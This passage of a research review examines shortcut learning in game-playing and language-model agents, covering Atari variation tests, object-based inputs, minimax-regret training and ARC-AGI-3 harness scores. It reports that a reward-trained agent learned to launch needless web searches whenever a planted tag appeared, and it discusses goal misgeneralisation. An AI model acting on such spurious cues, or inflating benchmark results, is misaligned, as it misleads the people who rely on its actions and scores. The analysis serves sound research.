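Instructions do help, however. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, had people play ten similar games, some with written advice from an earlier player. Advice cut the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25. It helped most when the rules were obscure or there were many hazards, and least when success depended on quick reactions. Without advice, the median person still solved nine of the ten games within ten lives, while double DQN completed no levels. If the same pattern holds for Atari, the instructions in the HackAtari study probably helped people more in Kangaroo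 than in Pong.

Recent comparisons have mostly used agents built on language models, which start with much prior knowledge of their own. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a test by Lowe and Keemink that resembles the masking experiment. They renamed every term in the card game Slay the Spire and found that part of the models' performance had depended on already knowing the game.

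Two other studies put people and language-model agents in the same games, but neither shows how people compare with deep RL agents. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) tracks how both change their decisions over repeated play, but leaves out reinforcement learning agents because they would need a different protocol. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) gives both the same interface and tests 21 to 30 college students per game. Its human reference consists of the one, three or five highest-scoring players, so it represents the best of a small group rather than a typical player.

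### People take shortcuts too

Prior knowledge can lead people into a shortcut. Dubey and colleagues gave 30 people a simple game with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in the empty space. The players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. Going to the princess is sensible in most games, but here it kept people from finding the hidden rewards.

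Wrong advice can have the same effect. One player in the experiment by Colas and colleagues read a false warning about green blocks and never touched them in the first three episodes. Other players touched them about five times on average in that period, so they could learn that the blocks were harmless.

The closest parallel to failing on an easier game is a classic experiment with water jars. For example, people might have to measure out 31 litres using jars that hold 20, 59 and 4 litres. They can fill the 59-litre jar, then pour off 20 litres once and 4 litres twice. After several problems with the same solution, they get jars that hold 18, 50 and 5 litres and a target of 13. Filling the 18-litre jar and pouring off 5 is enough, but the practised method gives 22. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* reports that many people who had practised the longer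 method declared such a problem insoluble, while a control group without the practice solved it easily. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* adds that people also stick to the long method when it still works but a much simpler one would do.

Not everyone generalises well, either. In one of Colas and colleagues' games, players had to discover new objects by combining old ones. A quarter of players tested combinations systematically and learned about as fast as the rule-inferring model, but 40% solved fewer than two of the four levels. *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization* reports an experiment in which people had to combine rules they had learned in order to respond to new cues. Only 72% of people did better than chance on the later tests, though this was far more than the 11% of ordinary neural networks that did.

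People may also avoid some shortcuts because they are bad at learning them. In *Feature blindness*, people classified objects by shape or overall colour and struggled to use small local features that would have given the right answer. In one experiment, they failed even after the researchers had pointed the features out. Convolutional networks lacked this preference for shape. Such a preference would protect people from a misleading patch of colour, but it would hinder them when the patch is the feature they need.

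Practice can also make people more rigid. *The evaluation of devaluation* describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people learned which response to give to each of four signals, either in one session or over four days. The researchers then swapped two of the responses. People with more practice made more errors of habit, but only when they had to respond quickly. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* reports a similar test after six days of training. Errors of habit were about 19 percentage points less common when people had 0.5 to 0.8 seconds to prepare than when they responded within half a second, and about 28 points less common when they had 1.1 to 1.4 seconds.

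Expert players might therefore make more errors than beginners just after a fast game like Pong changes, because they have stronger habits to overcome. The HackAtari study could not detect this because it tested only beginners. An expert who noticed the change could still correct the habit with a moment's thought, whereas an agent with fixed weights and no memory beyond the last few frames would keep making the same mistake.

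## Which changes to training or design reduce shortcuts?

An agent with fixed weights cannot unlearn a shortcut during a test, so any remedy has to be applied before testing. Designers can change the games an agent trains on, how the screen is presented to it, or how it turns that input into actions. So far these changes have worked well when colours are altered and fairly well when Pong's opponent is frozen, but they have helped little when a game's rules or layout change.

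### Many levels, or the right levels

The oldest remedy is to train on many versions of a game. When Karl Cobbe and his colleagues tried this in CoinRun, scores on new levels rose with the number of training levels, though some overfitting remained even with 16,000. In Procgen, their later benchmark of 16 games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels in some games to close the gap between training and test scores.

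These results concern overfitting, and reducing overfitting doesn't necessarily remove a shortcut. One agent learned to run past the coin after training on 100,000 levels that varied in almost everything except the coin's position. Moving the coin in a few of those levels helped.

In the two-cue model of Pong, varying the paddles' colours during training would leave the opponent's height equal to the ball's in every frame, so the network would learn the same weights. Only a variation that breaks this equality, such as freezing the opponent, would push the network towards relying on the ball.

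HackAtari can produce frozen opponents, and in a 2024 paper on the software, Quentin Delfosse and three colleagues proposed using it to make agents more robust as well as to test them. But someone has to suspect a shortcut before they can choose the variation that breaks it. An agent trained against a frozen opponent should also do well against one at test time, so that test becomes weak evidence of how the agent would cope with other changes. KataGo's developers had this problem when training on ring attacks stopped the old adversary but not new ones. A fair evaluation would keep some kinds of variation out of training.

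### A million demonstrations with a shortcut in them

A large and varied data set can still teach robots shortcuts. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied policies that learn by imitating recorded demonstrations instead of earning reward. Many such policies train on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million episodes that different laboratories recorded separately. In a simulator, the researchers told three of these policies to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the collection. All three consistently tried to pick up a can of Coke, a task found only in another part.

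Shortcut learning also appeared on a real robot when a policy called π0 was trained on two small sets of demonstrations. One set paired camera viewpoint A with instruction C, and the other paired viewpoint B with instruction D. When the robot received instruction D from viewpoint A, it carried out instruction C because it had learned to rely on the viewpoint and ignore the instruction.

Xing and colleagues measure how strongly a data set ties a relevant factor u, such as an object's position, to an irrelevant factor v, such as the viewpoint. Their index is

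Ī(u, v) = 2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

where H is entropy, the number of bits needed to specify a factor, and I is mutual information, the number of bits that one factor reveals about the other. An index of 0 means that the factors are independent, and 1 means that each determines the other. For a data set made of two equal parts that share no positions and no viewpoints, they prove that

Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4)

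where C adds up the entropies of both factors within each part. If each part has a single position and a single viewpoint, C is 0 and the index is 1. If each part has four equally likely positions and four equally likely viewpoints, each entropy is 2 bits, C is 8, and the index falls to 1/3.

More variety within each part therefore lowers the index, but it does not remove the shortcut. The viewpoint still reveals which part a demonstration came from, which narrows the eight positions to four. The mutual information remains one bit, and the index falls only because the total entropy grows.

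Weakening the link itself requires overlap between the parts. The researchers prove that the index is then at most 1 − C / (C + 4 − O), where O runs from 0 for no overlap to 4 for complete overlap. In the example with four positions and four viewpoints, sharing half of each between the parts gives O = 2 and lowers the limit from 1/3 to 1/5, while complete overlap lowers it to 0. The formulas assume that position and viewpoint are independent within each part, which is only roughly true of real recordings.

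The researchers also ran controlled tests with a simulated robot arm. They trained it with each range of viewpoints paired with its own set of object positions, then tested it with the pairings swapped. They report that shortcuts were encouraged by low variety within each part of the training data and large differences between the parts. Carefully chosen data augmentation, which edits existing recordings to add variety and make the parts more alike, reduced shortcuts in simulation and on a real robot.

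A designer who trains Atari agents on variations could repeat the mistake made in assembling the robot data. Suppose the opponent in Pong freezes only in episodes where the paddles are red. An agent could then learn to follow the ball when the paddles are red and copy the opponent otherwise, and it would fail against a frozen opponent when the paddles had their ordinary colours. Varying colour and behaviour independently would prevent this particular shortcut.

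### Training on the levels that expose a mistake

Even the right counterexamples may have little effect on what an agent learns if they are rare in the training set. Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for finding the cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the usual corner in 99% of levels. A mouse that only ever goes to that corner averages 0.99, while one that looks for the cheese averages 1. Training that gets the average to within 0.02 of the best possible score can produce either mouse.

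*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, the 2025 paper that analysed the keys and chests, proposes judging a policy by its worst level instead of its average. The regret of policy π on level θ is

regret(π, θ) = best possible return on θ − return of π on θ

and minimax training looks for the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of 1 when the cheese is elsewhere, while the mouse that looks for cheese has a regret of 0 everywhere. A training method that gets the largest regret down to 0.02 has to reject the corner rule, however rare the counterexamples are. The paper proves a general version of this: goal misgeneralisation remains possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret.

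Regret is a better guide than a low score, because a level that nobody can win produces a low score but no regret. In Pong with the lazy opponent, the pixel agent trained with PPO scores −15 and another agent in the same study scores 17, so PPO's regret is at least 32 points. A search for high regret would therefore keep returning to that variation.

In practice the best possible return is usually unknown, so training programs estimate regret and search for levels where the estimate is high. In small grid-world experiments, these regret-based methods resisted goal misgeneralisation better than training on randomly drawn levels, but did not always find the minimax policy. The guarantee also covers only levels that the program can generate. An ordinary Atari game has only one version, so someone must create variations before the method can search for high-regret levels.

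### Replacing pixels with objects

A designer can also leave the game unchanged and give the agent object-based inputs, in the hope that it will ignore irrelevant visual details. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric* (2025) criticises networks that learn directly from pixels as sensitive to noise and spurious correlations. Blüml and colleagues tested several of the paper's object-based inputs on the HackAtari variations.

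Four of these inputs are images. Object masks black out the background but leave the objects' pixels visible. Binary masks replace every object with a white box. Class masks also use boxes, but give each type of object its own shade. Planes put each type of object on a separate black-and-white image, so the network receives one image of the balls, another of the paddles and so on.

The other two inputs contain no picture. The Semantic Vector agent receives a list of numbers giving each object's type, position and size over two consecutive frames. The SCoBots, whose decision tree exposed the Pong shortcut, receive relations between objects. All of these agents learned with PPO. The table gives interquartile mean scores in the original game and then in the variation.

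| Game and change | Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | Class masks | Planes | Object list | SCoBots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player red | 99 → −1 | 94 → 80 | 96 → 96 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 96 | 87 → 87 | 51 → 51 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 391 → 4 | 216 → 99 | 259 → 256 | 222 → 216 | 371 → 390 | 38 → 38 | 21 → 21 |
| Amidar, enemies become pigs | 1,052 → 1,313 | 554 → 384 | 525 → 513 | 479 → 516 | 527 → 108 | 357 → 25 | 116 → 18 |
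| Pong, lazy opponent | 18 → −15 | 18 → 12 | 19 → 12 | 19 → 3 | 19 → 17 | 19 → −20 | 16 → 17 |
| Boxing, positions switched | 99 → 57 | 94 → −53 | 96 → −65 | 94 → 29 | 97 → 37 | 87 → −35 | 51 → 63 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 32 → 32 | 33 → 19 | 31 → 0 | 30 → 41 |
| Frostbite, ice floes still | 301 → 9 | 278 → 11 | 290 → 4 | 265 → 1 | 278 → 28 | 2,821 → 60 | 1,931 → 70 |
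| Kangaroo, no dangers | 13,525 → 0 | 112 → 0 | 8,425 → 0 | 112 → 0 | 1,800 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Binary masks largely solve the problem of colour changes. When the boxer turns red, the agent with binary masks performs as well as before, while the pixel agent loses all of its performance. Object masks give only partial protection because they still show the objects' colours.

However, a red boxer and a white one look the same to the binary-mask agent because its input contains no colour, not because it has learned that colour is irrelevant. The agent relies on another program to recognise the boxer, here one from the OCAtari family of tools, which can read object positions from the game's memory. Outside a simulator, a detector would have to find objects in real images, and an unfamiliar colour could mislead the detector as it did the pixel agent.

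Labelling objects by type gives agents a new way to fail. When pigs replace the enemies in Amidar, the binary masks look much the same, and the agent that uses them keeps its score. Scores drop sharply for the agents that use planes, an object list or relations, presumably because a pig counts as a different type of object and appears in an unfamiliar plane or place in the list. The pixel agent, which has no labels, does slightly better than it did with the original enemies.

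### Pong's opponent again

Pong is a harder test because every one of these inputs can include both paddles and the ball, and the height of the opponent's paddle still matches the ball's. Removing colour does not break that correlation. Yet all four image-based agents still beat the lazy opponent, and the one with planes scored 17. The agent with an object list scored −20, worse than the pixel agent and barely better than random play.

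An agent can receive the ball's exact coordinates and still ignore them. The agent given an object list did worst, and nobody has tested why the image-based agents did better. The theory of cue availability might explain the difference, since turning objects into boxes or separating them into planes could make a small ball easier for the network to use. However, an object list makes the ball as easy to read as the opponent, which counts against that explanation.

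The SCoBots' score of 17 is hard to attribute to relations alone. An earlier SCoBot's performance collapsed when its opponent became invisible, and its designers fixed this by deleting the opponent from the list of objects. The appendix to the study by Blüml and colleagues describes the SCoBots they tested only as pretrained agents supplied by their developers, so it is unclear whether these agents had been changed in the same way. If so, a person had noticed the shortcut and removed the cue. A policy people can read makes this possible, which is a real advantage, but someone still has to inspect it. Deleting the opponent also removes useful information, because a good Pong player can use the opponent's position to decide where to aim.

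Training length also complicates the comparison, because the agents with binary masks and planes trained for 40 million frames, a fifth as long as the pixel agent. Longer training can make an agent worse at variations, as it did in Freeway, so some of the masks' advantage in Pong could come from stopping earlier. Training a pixel agent for 40 million frames and testing it in the same way would settle this with little compute.

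### When the rules change

Representing a game as objects helps much less when the gameplay changes. In Frostbite with still ice, no agent in the table scored more than 70, although the agent with an object list had far outscored the pixel agent in the original game. In Seaquest without enemies, all seven agents scored 0. Kangaroo is less informative because four of the seven agents had scored 112 or less in the original, so their scores had little room to fall.

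By the performance-change formula, the pixel agent loses more than half its performance on 13 of the 15 variations that people also played, the agent with planes on 8 and the agent with binary masks on 7. The binary-mask agent's seven failures, in Bank Heist, Freeway, Frostbite, Kangaroo, Ms. Pac-Man, River Raid and Seaquest, all come from changes to how the game works or is laid out. The count slightly understates this agent's weakness, because it had never learned to play Asterix better than chance and so could hardly get worse at it.

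Masks did serious harm in a variation of Boxing that switched the two boxers' positions. The pixel agent lost less than half its score, but the agent with binary masks went from winning by 96 to losing by 65. Both boxers are white boxes in a binary mask, so the agent may have learned to identify the one it controlled by its position, which would be a shortcut created by the masks themselves. This can't be the whole explanation, because the agent with object masks also lost heavily, and those masks preserve the boxers' colours.

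The SCoBots come closest to coping with changed rules. They crossed the road 41 times in Freeway with the cars stopped, up from 30, and their score in River Raid rose from 2,230 to 2,741 when the game restricted firing. A rule about the distance to the nearest car can still apply when the car is stationary. But they failed in Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man, and they were weak players even before the rules changed, scoring 21 in ordinary Breakout compared with the pixel agent's 391.

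This weakness affects the summary figures, because an agent that scores low on the original games has fewer points to lose on the variations. The SCoBots' human-normalised score fell by about 0.2 on average between the original games and the variations, while the pixel agent's fell by about 1.2.

### Features learned before the game

If developers don't have a list of objects, they can instead train the visual part of the network beforehand, on a task unrelated to reward, and then freeze it. Reward can then no longer reshape the visual features around whatever happens to earn points in the training game, although it still determines how the policy uses them.

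Piccoli, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a version of this idea. For each game they collected a million frames of random play and trained several models on them, including one that separates moving objects from their surroundings and one that tracks key points on objects. During reinforcement learning these models stayed fixed. A small network looked at the current screen and decided how much weight to give each model's output, so that the policy received

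w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + w_kE_k

where E_i is the output of model i, converted to a common size, and the weights w_i add up to 1. PPO then trained the weighting network and the policy for 10 million steps.

The agent with pre-trained features and an ordinary PPO agent were both tested on HackAtari variations without further training. Against the lazy opponent in Pong, the agent with pre-trained features averaged 13.56, with a standard deviation of 6.43, and the ordinary agent averaged −12.6. Across 25 combinations of player and brick colours in Breakout, the agent with pre-trained features averaged about 45 and the ordinary agent about 13.

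The Breakout result is less impressive beside the scores in the unaltered game, where the new agent scored 346, or 396 after the researchers tuned its settings, and ordinary PPO scored 404. After the colours changed, the new agent kept only about an eighth of its score and ordinary PPO about a thirtieth. Binary masks, by contrast, let an agent keep nearly all of its score when the paddle and ball turned red.

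The Pong result is better, but its cause is unclear. The pre-training frames came from random play, where the ball and the opponent are also almost perfectly correlated. The agent could still have learned to copy the opponent from the frozen features. Perhaps a model trained to track moving objects represents the ball more clearly than a network trained only on reward. The ordinary agent's score also appears to come from earlier HackAtari research rather than a matched training run, so other differences between the agents could have contributed to the result.

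Frozen features also have weaknesses. Piccoli and colleagues first scored only about 100 points on Breakout, because their models were trained on frames from random play, which rarely clears many bricks, so the frames included few late stages of the game. Adding frames from expert play raised the score to 346. In another experiment, they removed the models one at a time. The agent's score held up until they removed the key-point model, which the agent had come to rely on, and then fell sharply.

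### Learning what causes what

None of these inputs includes an explanation of why the ball moves as it does. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, a 2025 paper by Elisabeth Dillies and her colleagues, addresses this with a tool called COMET. It extracts the objects from a game, links them to the game's internal variables, and searches for short equations that predict how each variable will change. A language model then suggests names for the variables so that people can read the result.

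For Pong, a simplified model of this kind might contain two equations:

next ball height = ball height + ball's vertical speed

next opponent height = opponent height + a step towards the ball

The ball's equation does not include the opponent. A planner using this model would predict the ball's path correctly whatever the opponent did, so it would not need to copy the opponent. If the opponent froze, only the equation for the opponent's movement would be wrong.

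Finding the right equations is the hard part, because in ordinary Pong play the opponent's height predicts the ball's height so well that an equation with the causation backwards can also fit the data. Access to the game's internal variables makes the correct equation easier to find, but a robot or an agent that sees only pixels would not have that access. The researchers validated COMET in Atari games including Pong and Freeway, where they could compare its equations with how the game works. An accurate model is not enough to make a player robust, and measuring the benefit would require testing an agent that plans with the model on the altered games.

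A fixed model would also be wrong wherever the rules change. In Freeway, its equations would predict that the stopped cars would move, and a planner using them might wait for traffic that never came. To cross as people do, the agent would have to detect that its prediction had failed and revise the equation during play. Blüml and colleagues' main tests keep agents' weights fixed, so in them this revision would count as an advantage of design only if it happened without retraining.

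### What is different about IMPALA?

IMPALA lost less performance on the variations than the other pixel agents, although it received no object list, pre-trained features or extra levels. According to Blüml and colleagues, its average human-normalised score fell by about 0.5, compared with 1.2 for PPO and between 1.0 and 1.4 for the four agents of the DQN family. It still scored above the reference human. If something in IMPALA's design happens to discourage shortcuts, adopting it would be the easiest remedy available.

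Its successes extend beyond Pong:

| Game and change | IMPALA | PPO from pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing Derby, fish on different sides | 34 → 27 | 41 → −98 |
| Boxing, positions switched | 94 → 94 | 99 → 57 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 303 → 76 | 391 → 4 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 11,514 → 8,252 | 1,406 → 1,158 |
| River Raid, colours changed | 17,421 → 721 | 16,186 → 368 |
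| Ms. Pac-Man, first alternative maze | 3,652 → 631 | 7,225 → 357 |
| James Bond, straight shots | 11,778 → 1,772 | 2,216 → 481 |

IMPALA is robust in some games, but its failures in the lower half of the table are as severe as PPO's. It also scored 0 in Bank Heist, Frostbite, Kangaroo and Seaquest. Its average is high because it is an interquartile mean, which leaves out most of those zeros and reflects several games in which IMPALA remained excellent.

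As in Pong, the possible explanations are IMPALA's correction for outdated policies, its way of collecting experience, its larger network, and differences in training settings and software.

Some independent evidence suggests that IMPALA's network helps. In the CoinRun research, Cobbe and his colleagues trained IMPALA's network and DQN's with the same algorithm, PPO, and IMPALA's did better on new levels. But the experiment tested for overfitting, and the cues kept their usual meaning, so it doesn't show whether the network reduces shortcuts.

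Other pixel agents besides IMPALA also coped with some of these changes. In Fishing Derby, i-DQN's score fell only from 32 to 20, while the scores of the other three agents in the DQN family collapsed. In Boxing with switched positions, i-DQN scored 67 and PPO 57, well below IMPALA but far above random play. Whatever protects an agent in one of these games may not be unique to IMPALA, and it may differ from game to game.

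No experiment has tested any of the candidate explanations separately. Researchers could start by training both algorithms with both networks. If robustness depended on the network, designers could easily adopt the more robust one. If it depended on the algorithm, researchers could then switch off the correction for outdated policies and vary the number of game copies, making one change at a time and including the lazy opponent in the tests.

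## Do agents built on pre-trained language and vision models also learn shortcuts?

The Atari agents trained from pixels began with random weights and learned everything they knew about a game by playing it. An agent built on a language model has a large head start because developers train the model on an enormous collection of text, and often images, before giving it a particular task. A model that accepts both text and images is called a vision-language model. Like a person facing a new game, the agent can already draw on information about balls, paddles and playing cards. It can also follow a rule written in its prompt, the text it receives before acting.

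Pre-training could prevent some shortcuts. In the two-cue model of Pong, a network that starts out relying on the ball never learns to rely on the opponent. But pre-training also teaches associations between words, and these could make some misleading cues easier to learn. Developers often train the model further with reward, which could strengthen either effect.

### New rules for a card game

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates worked answers, with reinforcement learning (RL), in which it produces its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, then continued training it with one method or the other, using equal computing power for each.

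In their card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24, using each number once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. For a king, 8, 4 and 2, a correct answer in training was 10 + 8 + 4 + 2. In the test, that sum became 27, and a correct answer was 13 × 2 − 8 ÷ 4. The prompt always stated the rule, but it never changed during training, so the model could ignore it and treat every face card as 10 without losing reward.

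The researchers also trained models on black cards and tested them on red ones. In a navigation task, they replaced compass directions with instructions such as "left", or moved the routes from New York to other cities.

| Change at test time | Before further training | After reward training | After more imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face cards worth 11 to 13, cards described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
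| Face cards worth 11 to 13, cards shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Red cards instead of black | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Left and right instead of compass directions, text only | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Routes in other cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The directions row shows the percentage of correct steps. Reward training raised the score in every row, and imitation lowered it. Training on one version of a task can therefore improve a pre-trained model's performance on another version.

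The gains under the new card rule were small, however. The reward-trained model still failed on 85% of the hands described in text, and its improvement could have come from better arithmetic rather than closer attention to the rule. Unlike the Atari agents, the model also had a checking program that flagged wrong answers and let it try again. Reward training raised the score under the new rule by 5.99 points when Chu and colleagues allowed ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 points when they allowed one.

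Imitation failed partly because the model had memorised the training rule, but when the cards were images, more imitation also made the model worse at recognising them. Memorisation was clearly a problem in another experiment, where the researchers applied reward training to a model that had already had too much fine-tuning. The model kept using the training rule, and reward training did not restore its performance under the new one. One would expect this if following the training rule still earned full reward in training.

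### A tag that triggers a web search

Reward training can also create a shortcut in a pre-trained model. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed this by planting a cue in the training questions. Their agent, based on the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could search the web or run Python code before answering. The agent trained on 500 factual questions, for which a search is useful, and 500 maths questions, for which code is useful. It earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

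In each training run, the researchers added one cue to all the factual questions and none of the maths questions. One cue was a tag that looked like the label of a web index, another was the word "reference" in brackets, and the last was an instruction to put the final answer between two formatting tags. None of them indicated whether a question needed a search. The researchers then gave the trained agent maths questions with and without the cue, and calculated

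Δ = search rate with the cue − search rate without it

The table gives the two search rates for DeepMath, the source of the maths training questions, and for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems the agent had not trained on.

| Cue | DeepMath, with and without cue | GSM8K, with and without cue |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | 22.6% and 2.7% | 40.1% and 0.9% |
| "Reference" tag | 9.5% and 1.8% | 21.3% and 1.2% |
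| Answer-format instruction | 23.4% and 1.7% | 9.5% and 0.0% |

The largest Δ was 39.2 points, for the web-index tag on GSM8K. Before training, the same cues made almost no difference to the search rate.

The shortcut arises in the same way as the one in Pong, although this task is not a game. The agent learns from reward when to search the web, and during training the tag and the question's content predict equally well when searching will be rewarded. The test is also cleaner than any in Pong, because researchers can add or remove a tag without changing the question.

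This shortcut may not show in the final score, because an agent can search needlessly, ignore the results and still answer correctly. With the web-index tag, the agent searched on 40.1% of the GSM8K problems, but its accuracy was only 1.4 points lower than without the tag.

Cues associated with code, such as the header of a programming notebook, had little effect when the researchers attached them to the maths questions instead. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent forms a shortcut only for a tool it has learned to use well. During training, accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on the factual questions but hardly improved on the maths questions. Their explanation is plausible, but it is based on one task the agent learned and one it did not, and the tasks differ in other ways.

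The cue's meaning also mattered. When the factual questions carried the code-related cues, the agent still learned to answer them, but its search rate on maths questions rose by at most 3.5 points. Those cues predicted whether searching would help as reliably as the web-index tag had. The model's existing associations probably made the web-index tag easier to connect with searching. A cue's meaning therefore seems able to make it easy for a language model to learn, much as its size on the screen can for an Atari agent.

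### Counterexamples and a penalty

The researchers then weakened the link between the answer-format instruction and searching. Δ on DeepMath fell from 21.7 to 11.7 points when 20% of the training questions with the instruction were not search questions, and to zero when 30% were not. In CoinRun, moving the coin in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure. One likely reason for the difference is that an agent that runs past the coin loses its reward, while one that searches needlessly often loses nothing. The training was also short, with 30 updates of 64 questions each, or about two passes through the data.

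The most effective remedy was to make needless searches costly. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the reward became

total reward = reward for the answer − 0.5 × number of unnecessary tool calls

With this penalty, Δ fell to 0.3 points or less for every cue, and the agent became more accurate on maths questions with the cue. But the designers had to know which kind of decision to supervise, and the agent depended on the judge being right. The published results for the penalty cover only maths questions, so they don't show whether the agent still searched when it needed to. The study also used a single small model and one training run per condition, so counterexamples may become effective at a different point in other settings.

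### Atari with written instructions

*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on 20 ordinary Atari games. Each model received written instructions, the current screen and a short history of play, then chose up to ten actions. The game paused while the model decided, so slow decisions did not use up playing time. Each score came from ten runs, each with 30 seconds of play.

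The researchers could also test publicly available deep RL agents on 16 of the games, each trained only on the game it played. These agents ranked first in 14 of these games, ahead of every vision-language model tested, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. General knowledge of the world evidently did not make up for a lack of practice at a particular game. The test did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

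Many of the failures involved movement. On multiple-choice questions about game screens, the models scored 61% to 100% at identifying what was there but only 47% to 74% at judging how things were moving. In one Breakout run, Gemini 3.1 Pro concluded that the ball was heading down and to the right when it was heading down and to the left, and moved the paddle the wrong way.

Other failures look more like reliance on a misleading cue. In the shooting game Assault, GPT-5.4 Mini kept firing upwards after the remaining alien had moved out of line with its gun, because it had earlier received a message that it had scored. In a more systematic test, Fu and colleagues took 28 cases, nearly all from turns in which a model had misjudged where objects were, and asked the models again. The models made such errors in 11 cases when given the full history of play, but in only 3 when given just the current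 screen.

The history therefore seems to have misled the models in some of these cases. This differs from the Pong shortcut because there is no evidence that training on the game's reward taught the models to rely on old screens. The comparison with deep RL agents provides no evidence about shortcuts, since both kinds of agent played unaltered games.

### Games nobody has seen before

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a collection of puzzle games designed to be unlike any existing game. The player sees a grid of coloured squares, receives no instructions, and has to work out the rules and the aim. Ten people attempted each game, and the designers considered including it only if at least two of them completed every level. The paper's claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people could solve each game, not that every person solved them all.

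The score for each completed level is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions in a human baseline and a is the number the agent took, with a cap for agents that beat the baseline. An agent that takes 20 actions when the baseline is 10 gets 25% for that level.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%, when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16% for Opus 5. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

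The two results come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. The 62.7% comes from the Standard harness, which treats all developers' models alike and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The 99.9% comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own model to preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. The 62.7% is therefore the figure to compare with other models' scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises reports that compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the Standard harness.

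With its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 35.2% in the Standard harness and 96.7% in the Provider Adapter. A model can therefore score low because it keeps too little of its earlier work, and it may also score low because it struggles with spatial layouts. *DiG-bench* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed five text games that imitated the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games, although the model had scored only 0.40% on the benchmark at its launch.

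A high score may also reflect training on similar tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games became public, so the company could have trained it on similar puzzles, though there is no proof that it did. Opus 5's advantage was smaller on a private set of puzzle games. ARC Prize keeps its test games private, which prevents a model from memorising them but not from practising on similar games.

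### The test that is still missing

Success on an unfamiliar game is good evidence that an agent can learn new rules, but it doesn't show which cues the agent uses. An agent might identify its own piece by its colour rather than by how it responds to the controls, and it could still complete every level as long as the colour stayed the same. Later levels in ARC-AGI-3 combine ideas from earlier ones, so they would expose some false rules, but they would separate a particular cue from what the task requires only by chance.

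ARC Prize found that Astra's notes recorded objects, rules and plans in a compact notation that people can partly read. Like the decision tree in Pong, such notes can suggest what an agent relies on but cannot confirm it.

Fu and colleagues removed old screens and messages from the models' prompts but left the Atari games unaltered. Neither they nor ARC Prize reports retesting a model after simplifying a game or separating a cue in it from what the task requires. To test a vision-language model for the Pong shortcut, researchers would first have to train it with reward on ordinary Pong until it won reliably. Without that training, the model would have had no chance to learn the shortcut from Pong's rewards, and if it played badly, it would have little score to lose against the lazy opponent. After training, researchers could fix the model's weights, freeze the opponent, and see whether the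 model still returned the ball.
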